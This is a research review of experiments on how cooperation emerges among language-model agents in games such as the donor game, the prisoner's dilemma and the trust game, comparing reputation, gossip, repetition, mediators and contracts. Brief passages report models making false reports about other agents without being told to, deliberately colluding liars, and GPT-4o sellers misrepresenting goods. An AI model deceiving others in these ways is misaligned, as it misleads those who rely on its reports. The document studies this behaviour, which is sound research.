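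Each agent writes a one-sentence strategy before the game, and the program repeats it in later prompts. The six agents with the most units survive into the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes did five runs of ten generations for each model.

A donor might read that the recipient gave 60 per cent of its units to its last partner, and that this partner had given 50 per cent to another agent the round before. The chain goes back up to three steps, which Vallinder and Hughes chose as the minimum that would let agents excuse a refusal to help an ungenerous agent.

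| Model | Average change in share donated, per generation, best run |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +4.35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +1.23% |
| GPT-4o | −1.65% |

By the tenth generation, a randomly chosen Claude agent planned to give away 62 per cent of its units on its first move, and a randomly chosen GPT-4o agent planned to give 6 per cent. But cooperation took hold in only three of the five Claude runs. First-generation agents in those three runs had given 50, 53 and 54 per cent on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation needs a minimum initial level to take hold in a society. Five runs are weak evidence for a threshold, although theory also predicts that a good reputation benefits an agent only if enough others act on it.

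Vallinder and Hughes shortened the records but did not remove them. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and not at all among Gemini agents. They suggest that longer records may help agents judge a recipient fairly, or may simply show them how generous the population is. Shuffling the records would separate these explanations, because a shuffled record still contains information about the population.

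Claude's donations could also have risen for reasons other than reputation. New Claude agents often planned to give more than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so each rewriting may have pushed donations up. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem in a different game by adding a neutral condition, in which success does not affect who survives. Vallinder and Hughes have some evidence that generosity helped agents survive, since more generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations of the best Claude run, compared with only two of the best GPT-4o run.

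In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Gemini agents did so in 14.29 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents did so in only 0.06 per cent, yet they finished somewhat richer than in the version without punishment. The threat of punishment may have been enough to cause this gain, but results varied so much between runs that it could be due to chance.

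### Ratings, gossip and a choice of partners

Ren and colleagues removed parts of their reputation system one at a time. They used twenty copies of GPT-4o mini, half prompted to be self-interested and half altruistic. In the main scenario, pairs of agents played the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments.

After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner and scores it from −1 to 1. The agent also rates how it imagines others see it. It then decides whether to keep the partner for future rounds and whether to gossip to another agent. The listener judges how credible the gossip is from the speaker's reputation and from how much past gossip the listener has found unreliable.

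Ren and colleagues also tested a voluntary energy-saving scheme and an investment game in which one player could break a promise to share the returns. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Ratings only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
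| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The full system also raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 10 to 95 per cent with Qwen3 Plus and from 25 to 95 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Ratings made most of the difference, but this is only weak evidence for indirect reciprocity. Without gossip, an agent can rate only the partners it has met, so it knows nothing about how they treated others. The 90 per cent rate therefore came from agents remembering their own partners and dropping the bad ones, which is closer to direct reciprocity. Agents also rated themselves, which may have encouraged them to behave well by making them think about how others saw them. Testing peer ratings without self-ratings would show whether it did.

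About 90 per cent of the gossip in the energy-saving scenario was positive, which Ren and colleagues contrast with human gossip. But 85 per cent of choices there were cooperative, so honest agents would have had mostly good things to report.

### How models judge a refusal

Agents that are given no rule for judging others have to use their own. The hardest case to judge is a refusal to help someone with a bad reputation, which people in Yamamoto and colleagues' study rated as neither good nor bad. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, to judge this case and three others.

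Each of the 43,200 prompts described one person asking another for something such as money or food. The prompt stated whether the person asking had a good or bad reputation and whether the other person helped. The model then judged the potential helper as good or bad. Almost all the models approved of helping a good person and disapproved of refusing one. They differed on whether to approve of helping a bad person and of refusing one, and four standard rules each give a different combination of answers to these two questions.

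| Rule | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Simulated cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |

The last column comes from a simulation of 100 players in which the recipient of help gained five times what the helper gave up. Each player's strategy was to always help, never help or help only those with a good reputation, and players tended to copy others who earned more. All players agreed on each player's reputation, and they occasionally made mistakes. Shunning did worst because it gave a bad reputation to anyone who met a player with a bad reputation, whether or not they helped.

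Most models' judgements were between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger models in a family tended to be closer to standing, so they were more willing to excuse somebody who refused to cooperate with a defector. Only Llama 3.3 70B was close to stern judging, while Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule.

The best rule depends on whether players agree about reputations. When each player held private opinions in the simulation, Llama's judgements produced almost no cooperation. Under stern judging, as under standing, one mistaken opinion leads to further disagreements. Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgements, which were close to image scoring, sustained moderate cooperation whether opinions were public or private. Image scoring avoids these disagreements because it ignores the recipient's reputation.

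When Pires and colleagues told models to maximise cooperation, the models moved towards image scoring. For models that were already close to standing, this meant moving towards a worse rule when reputations are public. Small inconsistencies also reduced cooperation. GPT-4o was close to simple standing but produced little cooperation in the simulation, because it sometimes approved of refusing to cooperate with someone who had a good reputation.

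The models in this study only made judgements, and the simulation assumed that people would adopt those judgements completely. The study does not show whether a model that excuses a refusal would then help the agent that refused.

In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for rules that keep cooperation stable in public-goods games, where not contributing hurts every other member of the group. In groups of three, all the most successful rules require a player with a good reputation to contribute if both others have good reputations and not to contribute if exactly one has a bad reputation. Language models became more inclined to defect when they had more information about the group, but they did not follow the whole rule.

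### Public gossip among strangers

Zhu and colleagues removed direct reciprocity by having each pair of agents meet only once. Nine copies of a model play 36 encounters, and each agent is the donor in four of them. Helping takes 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient 5. The recipient then chooses a tone, from praise to harsh criticism, and posts a comment about the donor that everyone can read. The agents are told to maximise their own long-term score, and none receives a rule for judging others.

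In the open-ended version, agents are told in the prompt that the game continues indefinitely and that points are worth 1 per cent less with each round of delay. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium if a point in the next round is worth at least 0.2 points now. Here it is worth 0.99, so the incentive to cooperate is strong. In the fixed-length version, agents know that the game ends after 36 rounds, and theory predicts that they will always defect. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs.

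| Model | Open-ended, no gossip | Open-ended, gossip | Fixed length, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, without reasoning | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, with reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |

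Gossip raised cooperation in every model. The prompt in the gossip condition warned donors that the recipient's comment might affect how others treated them, which could explain part of the increase. But six of the eight models hardly ever helped in the fixed-length version, which contained the same warning, so most models cooperated only when a good reputation could continue to benefit them. GPT-4o mini helped almost as often in the fixed-length version, so its cooperation is much weaker evidence that it responded to the incentive.

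These agents defected from the start of a game with a known end, whereas GPT-5 cooperated until the last round of Pal and colleagues' ten-round matches. Zhu and colleagues' prompt may have contributed to the difference, because it described the agents as rational and far-sighted and had them check whether deviating would increase their total payoff.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond more closely to incentives than chat models do. The cleanest comparison is DeepSeek V3.1, which they tested with and without reasoning. In the donor game, it behaved almost identically in both modes. The gap was wider when pairs played a prisoner's dilemma and both players commented afterwards, with gossip bringing cooperation to 100 per cent with reasoning and 68 per cent without it.

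Reputation scored low in CoopEval, so the success of gossip may depend on its form. Cooperation fell sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced the written comments with an unexplained 1 or 0. Even when told that 1 was positive and 0 negative, several models still cooperated less than they did with written comments.

A short signal also makes justified refusals harder to recognise. In the equilibrium that Zhu and colleagues construct, donors refuse anyone with a refusal on record, so refusing a defector damages the donor's own reputation, as it does under image scoring. A written comment could explain the refusal, but the defector writes it and has little reason to defend the agent that refused to help.

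### False reports and discarded names

Zhu and colleagues' proof assumes honest reports, but the recipient gains nothing by telling the truth, because its comment affects only how others treat the donor. Some models made false reports without being told to. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and Qwen3-235B condemned a donor that had helped. These two models also had the lowest cooperation rates with gossip, which suggests, but does not prove, that false reports partly caused the low rates.

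To test false gossip, Zhu and colleagues added two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the colluders. The ordinary agents could check some reports against their own experience. For example, an agent that had helped a colluder would know the colluder was lying if it reported that the agent had refused.

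*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) found a larger effect among ten agents that were not language models and learned the donor game by trial and error. Cooperation was 73 per cent when the agents had to share their opinions honestly and 47 per cent when they could manipulate the opinions they shared.

Even accurate gossip fails if an agent with a bad record can change its name and return as a newcomer, which security researchers call whitewashing. Suppose donors in Zhu and colleagues' game helped every newcomer. An agent could refuse to help, saving 1 point, then change its name and still receive 5 points from its next partner. The others could prevent this by refusing to help newcomers until they had helped somebody, but then an honest newcomer would miss out on 5 points if its first turn was as a recipient. *Manipulation-resistant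 reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes this kind of social harm as unavoidable when pseudonyms are easy to replace.

Vallinder and Hughes, Ren and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues all gave their agents fixed names, so their results do not show how much agents would cooperate if they could escape a bad reputation by taking a new name (whitewashing). The Claude agent that planned to give 62 per cent when it had no information would be an attractive target for whitewashers if it treated later newcomers the same way.

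*Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses when reputation alone fails to give agents an incentive to behave well, because they can abandon an identity, and how financial penalties can restore that incentive. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested such a penalty in a market where GPT-4o agents bought and sold goods. Sellers knew the quality of their goods, while buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings. When ratings were the only check, sellers misrepresented their goods.

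Lei and colleagues then let sellers back a claim with a deposit. A buyer could pay a small fee to challenge the claim and would win the deposit if it was false. This reduced deception. The seller puts up the deposit before the sale, so it would not get the money back by changing its name afterwards.

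## The 2026 comparison of four mechanisms in one test

CoopEval compares mechanisms for cooperation between language models by keeping the games and models fixed and changing only the mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Most experiments in this area test one mechanism with their own choice of models, payoffs and prompts, so their results cannot show whether, for example, a reputation system works better than repeated play.

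### Games, models and scoring

CoopEval has four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a three-player public-goods game in which the pool grows by half.

In the traveller's dilemma, two players each choose a whole number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. If they differ, the player who chose the lower number gets that number plus two, and the other player gets the lower number minus two. The table lists one player's points.

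| | Partner chooses 2 | Partner chooses 3 | Partner chooses 4 | Partner chooses 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses 2** | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Player chooses 3** | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| **Player chooses 4** | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| **Player chooses 5** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Two players who choose 5 get 5 points each, but either could get 6 by choosing 4. A player who expects the partner to choose 4 does better with 3, and a player who expects 3 does better with 2. This undercutting ends only when both choose 2 and get 2 points each.

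In the trust game, the players have different roles. An investor with 5 dollars has already given 1 to a trustee and decides whether to give the other 4. The trustee's business quadruples the money it receives, and the trustee decides, without seeing the investor's choice, whether to share the proceeds equally. If both cooperate, each gets 10 points. If the investor gives everything and the trustee keeps the proceeds, the trustee gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. If neither cooperates, each gets 4. The trustee always gets more by keeping the proceeds, so an investor who expects this will keep the 4 dollars. The models receive only the points and neutral action names, not the story.

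Tewolde and colleagues added the stag hunt as a check but left it out of the averages, because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in that game.

The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each played with every possible combination of partners, including copies of itself, three times under each mechanism except reputation, where partners changed at random every round. The models made more than 50,000 decisions.

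In the repetition and reputation tests, the prompt gave the chance of another round as 80 per cent and showed the last three rounds. Every match actually lasted 15 rounds, because ending matches at random would have made the scores vary widely. The score counts the first round in full, the second at 0.8 of its value, the third at 0.64 and so on, to reflect the stated chance of reaching each round. Stopping at 15 rounds shifts a score by at most 4.2 per cent of the game's payoff range. About half of the score comes from the first three rounds, so a group that is slow to start cooperating cannot make up much of the loss later.

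CoopEval has two versions of reputation. The simple version shows an agent what happened in its partner's recent rounds. The detailed version also shows the recent rounds of that partner's earlier partners, of their partners, and so on. Under mediation and contracts, the agents propose mediators or contracts and vote on which one to use.

### What the theory guarantees

The theorem behind CoopEval covers any outcome that every player prefers to a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Mutual cooperation is such an outcome in all four dilemmas. Players can sustain it in a subgame perfect equilibrium under each mechanism, although repetition and reputation require a high enough continuation probability. Reputation also requires complete records, including those of partners' partners, so that players can apply the standing rule.

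Agents that see only three rounds do not meet this last condition. For the versions that CoopEval tested, Tewolde and colleagues prove the weaker result that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium if the record is long enough and further rounds are likely enough. In a Nash equilibrium, players may not want to carry out the punishment they threaten. Under simple reputation, for example, refusing to cooperate with a defector damages an agent's own record, as it does under image scoring.

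The incentive to cooperate was nevertheless strong. With a continuation probability of 0.8, players can expect an average of four more rounds after the current one. The table compares the points a player gains by defecting once with the points they can expect to lose if nobody cooperates afterwards.

| Game | Gain from defecting | Expected later loss |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 4 |
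| Public-goods game | 0.5 | 2 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 1 | 12 |
| Trust game (trustee) | 10 | 24 |

If models responded only to the size of this incentive, they would cooperate most in the traveller's dilemma and least in the trust game.

### The ranking

The table below gives the payoffs from each game, normalised so that 0 is the payoff if all defect and 1 is the payoff if all cooperate. The last column gives the mean normalised payoffs.

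| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public-goods game | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Detailed reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |

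Contracts came first on average, but almost all of their lead over mediation came from the public-goods game. In the other games the two were close, with mediation slightly ahead in the trust game. Repetition did better than either in the trust game, but much worse in the public-goods game and the traveller's dilemma.

With repetition, the results were nearly the opposite of what the incentives would lead one to expect. Cooperation was highest in the trust game, where the threat of losing future cooperation was weakest relative to the temptation to defect, and low in the traveller's dilemma, where that threat was strongest. Part of the reason is that GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the traveller's dilemma and the public-goods game, although they had been told they would probably meet the same partners again.

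Scores under the same mechanism also varied widely between models. Under mediation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both versions of Gemini scored between 0.85 and 0.87, while GPT-4o scored 0.24. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned from full cooperation, because other models paid it. These payments cancel out across the players in a match, so they do not inflate the mechanism's average.

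Three repeats can leave an individual model's score unreliable. Claude averaged 0.85 points in the public-goods game with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. The standard error was 0.62 points, too large to tell whether Claude usually does badly in that game. Tewolde and colleagues base their conclusions on averages over many match-ups, which are much steadier.

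The ranking is nearly reversed in the stag hunt. Mutual cooperation in this game gives each player 5 points, and the models averaged 3.67 with no mechanism. Simple reputation raised the average to 4.96, detailed reputation to 4.89, repetition to 4.79, mediation to 4.71 and contracts to only 4.33. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B gained little or nothing from contracts. Past rounds seem to have provided the assurance about a partner that this game requires. The models could therefore use a partner's record when cooperating was the best reply to a cooperator, but they did much worse when defecting against a cooperator earned more points.

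### Why reputation did badly

Under simple reputation, bad records can spread from agent to agent. If one agent defects, its next partner may defect in response, which leaves both with a defection on record. Their next partners may then do the same, so the number of agents with a bad record can double every round. The models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, which is often enough for this to happen.

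The detailed version scored lower, even though its records can show whether a partner's defection was a response to somebody else's. Tewolde suggests that the extra information becomes clutter, which is plausible because the prompt nests each partner's history inside another agent's and can list the same match several times. Even in the longer record, three rounds of history cannot always show who defected first.

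The evidence that detail does harm is weaker than it looks from the averages, because nearly two thirds of the gap between the versions comes from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues also varied the continuation probability δ and the number of rounds shown. The table gives the average payoffs, which would be 1 if everyone defected and 2 if everyone cooperated.

| δ | Rounds shown | Repetition | Simple reputation | Detailed reputation |
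|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | 1.864 | 1.536 | 1.467 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1.770 | 1.407 | 1.358 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 1.840 | 1.321 | 1.406 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.849 | 1.494 | 1.540 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 1.847 | 1.422 | 1.414 |

Detailed reputation scored higher than simple reputation in two of the five settings and almost the same in a third. Vallinder and Hughes found that longer chains of information helped cooperation grow among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Whether detail helps may depend on how the prompt presents it and on the other players.

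Tewolde suggests that the lack of a shared rule for judging others may also have held reputation back. CoopEval left each agent to decide for itself whether a refusal was justified. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment had no such rule either and cooperated in most encounters. But those agents were copies of one model and so probably judged one another in similar ways. Helping also gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up, compared with twice in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, and the agents read written comments instead of lists of moves. Running CoopEval with a stated rule, such as standing, would show how much the missing rule matters.

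People do not always find reputation harder than repetition. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which people tended to give more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity. The experiment is only loosely comparable to reputation, because it tested whether people who had received help went on to help somebody else, which does not require judging anyone's record.

### A more likely future did not help

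A higher δ makes future cooperation more valuable, but scores in the prisoner's dilemma did not rise with it. Under repetition, they dipped at 0.8 and recovered at 0.9. This is not evidence that the agents reasoned poorly, because all three values of δ are well above the threshold of 0.5 for cooperation.

The decline under reputation is harder to explain. Results under simple reputation fell steadily from 1.536 to 1.321, and those under detailed reputation were lower at 0.8 and 0.9 than at 0.7. Tewolde and colleagues call this counterintuitive, because a less certain future should weaken the incentive to cooperate.

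The scoring method may explain part of the fall in the score as δ rises. The first round makes up about 30 per cent of the score when δ is 0.7, 20 per cent when it is 0.8 and 10 per cent when it is 0.9. Under reputation, the models cooperated more with partners that had no history than with partners that had cooperated in the previous round. Everyone lacks a history in the first round, so cooperation probably started relatively high and then declined. A higher δ gives more weight to later rounds, so in that case the score would fall even if the models ignored δ. Cooperation rates for each round would show whether this happened.

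The results from the five settings also make the ranking of the top mechanisms less certain. The main test used a δ of 0.8 and three rounds of history, which was the worst setting for repetition. In the other four, repetition scored between 1.840 and 1.864 in the prisoner's dilemma, about the same as mediation at 1.833 and contracts at 1.843. The three mechanisms may perform about equally well in a simple two-player game. Contracts had a clear advantage over repetition in the public-goods game and the traveller's dilemma, but Tewolde and colleagues did not vary the settings in those games.

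### When better-scoring models spread

The ranking assumes that all six models are equally common, but users would probably switch to models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues simulate this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which types that score above average become more common.

Each model starts with a sixth of the population. In every step, the simulation calculates how many points each model would earn on average against the current population. It then updates each share as follows and rescales them all so that they add up to 1:

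new share ∝ old share × *e*^(0.1 × average payoff).

If one model earns a point more than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 10.5 per cent in one step and by a factor of 2.7 in ten. Tewolde and colleagues calculate the average payoff in the population that remains after 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
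| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a mechanism, selection removes GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperates, because the others exploit it. With one of these three mechanisms in place, models that cooperate with each other spread at the expense of those that don't. The table omits reputation because partners change every round under that mechanism, so there is no separate payoff for each pairing of models to use in the simulation.

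In one public-goods simulation with contracts, Qwen3-30B began with the second-highest payoff and ended with the second-lowest. Its early payoff depended on playing with models that later became rare.

The near-perfect scores reflect a change in the mix of models rather than in how any model plays, and they also reflect fewer kinds of encounter. Under repetition in the traveller's dilemma, the surviving population earned the maximum of 5 points every time, and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning was the only model to do so in all three repeats. The survivors were therefore probably mostly copies of that model or models that behaved like it. Za and colleagues found that copies may cooperate because each expects the other to make the same choice. A score of 0.992 among such survivors is therefore weaker evidence for repetition than the same score among six different models would be.

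The selection process also included only six models, two of them versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and no new models could enter. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, cooperation broke down repeatedly when occasional mutations reintroduced defectors. A developer could similarly build an agent to exploit the surviving models, and Tewolde and colleagues list tests against such agents as future work.

### The reasons models gave

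To find out why the models chose as they did, Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read the models' written reasoning and identify which of 15 kinds of justification it contained. They left out Gemini without reasoning because they had prompted it to give no explanation.

Under every mechanism, the most common justifications for cooperating were that it earned the most points and that it was the best reply to other rational players. Concern for fairness or social norms was almost entirely absent. This fits the idea that the mechanisms work by making cooperation earn more points, but the models had been prompted to maximise their points, which could also explain why their justifications mentioned them.

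Under repetition and reputation, the models often justified their choices by citing trust or a wish to influence other players' later choices. They rarely did so under mediation and contracts. Reciprocity appeared occasionally under repetition, mainly in the reasoning of Gemini and Claude, but not under reputation, where the models seem not to have thought of rewarding a stranger for helping somebody else. Uncertainty about other players' intentions was especially common under reputation, appearing in 58 per cent of the reasoning.

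Tewolde suggests an explanation he calls "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and turn that into a good decision. A contract states the new payoffs outright. With a mediator, the agent's final choice is only whether to delegate. Reputation requires an agent to interpret a history, predict from it what the partner will do, and decide how to respond.

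The reasons are consistent with this account but do not establish it. For mediation and contracts, GPT-5.2 read only the reasoning behind the final choice, which came after the agents had selected a mediator or contract, so the figures leave out any doubts they had while proposing and voting. The agents may also have had little left to doubt by then. Under a well-designed contract, cooperating gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the others do, so it need not predict their behaviour. Under reputation, even an agent that understands the rules perfectly must guess whether its current and later partners will cooperate.

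Contracts may have done well because they were easy to understand or because they removed the risk of trusting others. The stag hunt is some evidence against the first explanation, since the weaker models struggled with contracts there. Tewolde and colleagues also warn that contracts might be too complicated for less capable models in harder games. An experiment could test the two explanations by keeping a contract's payments the same but describing them more confusingly. If scores fell sharply, ease of understanding would be the better explanation.

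### A different order in a market

CoopEval tested one version each of repetition, mediation and contracts, and two of reputation. Tewolde calls the results "a starting point rather than a verdict" on each type of mechanism. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, show how much the mechanisms' ranking can change in another setting.

Ng and Shen ran a market of 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents for 200 rounds. Each agent could produce one of three goods and earned points only by consuming the other two, so it had to trade. An agent could defect by taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. From round 51, Ng and Shen gradually added 16 agents programmed to always defect. The table shows the total points the average honest agent earned in four of the eight versions they ran.

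| Rules added to the market | First 50 rounds | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 1,556 |
| None, messages only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |

Mediation performed best in this test, while contracts and reputation did worse than having no mechanism. Both were already behind in the first 50 rounds, so the programmed defectors cannot be the only cause.

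In CoopEval's baseline, agents met only once and nearly always defected. In the market baseline, agents could talk, dealt with the same neighbours throughout and saw a record of their past trades with each partner. They already had the benefits of repetition before Ng and Shen added anything, so a contract had less to improve.

Contracts also took more effort in the market than in CoopEval. Two agents had to agree on a contract for each deal, with a penalty of 6 points for breaking it, and many proposals were rejected or expired. Agents completed 2,717 trades with contracts available and 12,563 without any added rules. In CoopEval, the agents agreed on one contract and then played a single game under it. The market results come from a single model and one run per version, so they do not establish a new ranking, but they give reason to doubt that contracts are best in every setting.

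### Similarity scores and newer models

All six of CoopEval's models date from 2025 or earlier. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reran the prisoner's dilemma without a mechanism on nine models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. All except GPT-4o defected essentially every time, as in the original test. The study did not rerun the four mechanisms, so it confirms the baseline for newer models but not the ranking of the mechanisms.

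They tested a fifth mechanism instead, which tells each agent how similar its partner is to it, from 0 to 100 per cent. Suppose a partner makes the same choice as the player with probability *b* and otherwise defects. Cooperating then earns an expected 2*b* points and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if *b* is above one half. This reasoning treats the player's own choice as evidence about the partner's, which some decision theorists reject because the player's choice does not cause the partner's.

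Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0 per cent, reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 per cent and not at all at 100 per cent. Some models did not examine where the score came from. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the prompt said the score was based on random dice rolls or coin tosses.

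Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores by comparing how the models answered sets of test questions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff was 1.728 when the questions concerned moral choices, 1.712 for personality and 1.016 for expert knowledge, where the models' answers differed most. When the models judged the similarity themselves, the average payoff ranged from 1.400 to 1.800.

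Kundu and colleagues rank the versions based on moral choices and personality second among all the mechanisms, just above mediation. However, they compare payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma with CoopEval's averages over four games, which are lower because the public-goods game and the traveller's dilemma are harder. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma alone, contracts scored 1.843, mediation 1.833 and repetition 1.770. Those two versions scored below repetition, and the best version overall, at 1.800, scored below mediation.

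## Mediators that act and mediators that advise, 2025 to 2026

The delegation mediator that came second to contracts in CoopEval is a published rule and sends no messages. Other researchers use "mediator" for a language model that joins a conversation between disputing parties and tries to move them towards agreement. This kind of mediator can ask questions and suggest terms, but it cannot act for anyone.

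Researchers use delegation mediators to test whether players recognise when a conditional commitment deserves their trust. Tests of conversational mediators instead measure how well the mediator brings others to a consensus, and the disputing parties are usually part of the test setup.

### Proposing, voting and delegating

In the first of three stages in CoopEval's mediation test, each agent designs a mediator by naming the action the mediator will play for each possible number of players who delegate to it. In a two-player game, a proposal therefore specifies one action for a single delegator and one for two. The mediator plays the same action for everyone who delegates, and because that action depends only on their number, it cannot react to what an independent player does.

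In the second stage, every agent sees all the proposals and approves as many as it likes. The proposal with the most approvals wins, and a random draw settles ties. Tewolde and colleagues offered only the winning mediator because agents given all of them at once could pick different ones with similar rules and fail to coordinate. In the last stage, each agent sees the winning rule and sets a probability for delegating and for each ordinary action.

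The prompts they published contain two example rules for a two-player game. The table shows one player's points in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Mediator's rule | Both delegate | Player delegates, partner defects | Player defects, partner delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate only if both delegate | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate for any delegator | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The first rule protects a player who delegates alone, while the second leaves that player open to exploitation. The rules differ in a single entry and give the same result when both players delegate, so an agent that checks only that result will miss the second rule's flaw.

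Tewolde and colleagues checked how often the proposed rules made universal delegation a Nash equilibrium that would lead to full cooperation. The rules did so 80 to 89 per cent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. The rate was about 22 per cent lower in the traveller's dilemma and the public-goods game. GPT-4o's proposals were likely to fail in both of these games, while Qwen3-30B's were likely to fail in the traveller's dilemma and GPT-5.2's in the public-goods game.

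In the three-player public-goods game, a rule that contributes for two delegators as well as for three keeps one refusal from ending all cooperation. But a player who stays out while the other two delegate gets 2 points instead of 1.5, so universal delegation is not an equilibrium. In the traveller's dilemma, a rule that picks 5 for two delegators fails only if it also picks 5 for a lone delegator, because an independent player can then choose 4 and get 6 points.

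Even a sound rule cannot make delegating the best choice against every partner in the traveller's dilemma or the trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, the best reply depends on the partner's number, but the rule must fix one number in advance for an agent that delegates alone. An agent therefore has to consider whether its partner will delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the protective rule makes this unnecessary.

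### Which models delegated

At least one mediator or contract won every player's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Mediators in the public-goods game were one of two exceptions. In the last stage, the weaker models GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did not consistently delegate to the winning mediator. Tewolde and colleagues give this as the reason mediation scored below contracts. The table shows each model's average points under mediation.

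| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public-goods game | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.08 | 1.33 | 4.47 | 9.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 1.94 | 1.33 | 4.72 | 9.78 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 2.00 | 1.33 | 4.44 | 9.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.92 | 1.22 | 4.61 | 8.94 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.75 | 1.16 | 3.28 | 9.06 |
| GPT-4o | 1.31 | 1.06 | 2.47 | 6.33 |
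| *If all cooperate* | 2 | 1.5 | 5 | 10 |
| *If all defect* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a delegator under the protective rule gets 3 points if its partner cooperates without delegating. This may explain why Claude's average score was slightly higher than it would have been under full cooperation.

In some replies, GPT-4o identified delegating as the dominant action but randomised anyway, as it had without a mechanism, so some of its refusals were not due to distrust.

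The mediation score therefore combines the abilities to design a sound rule, recognise one in a vote and use it. Researchers could test the last ability alone by skipping the design and voting stages and supplying the protective rule themselves. A low score would then suggest distrust or confusion, since the agents could not have chosen a bad rule.

### Delegating one trade at a time

The market agents in Ng and Shen's experiment also proposed and voted on a mediator's rule, but decided separately for each trade whether to delegate. The rule could carry out a trade as proposed, split the difference between two offers or cancel the exchange. If both agents delegated, neither could take the goods without delivering, and the mediator charged no fee.

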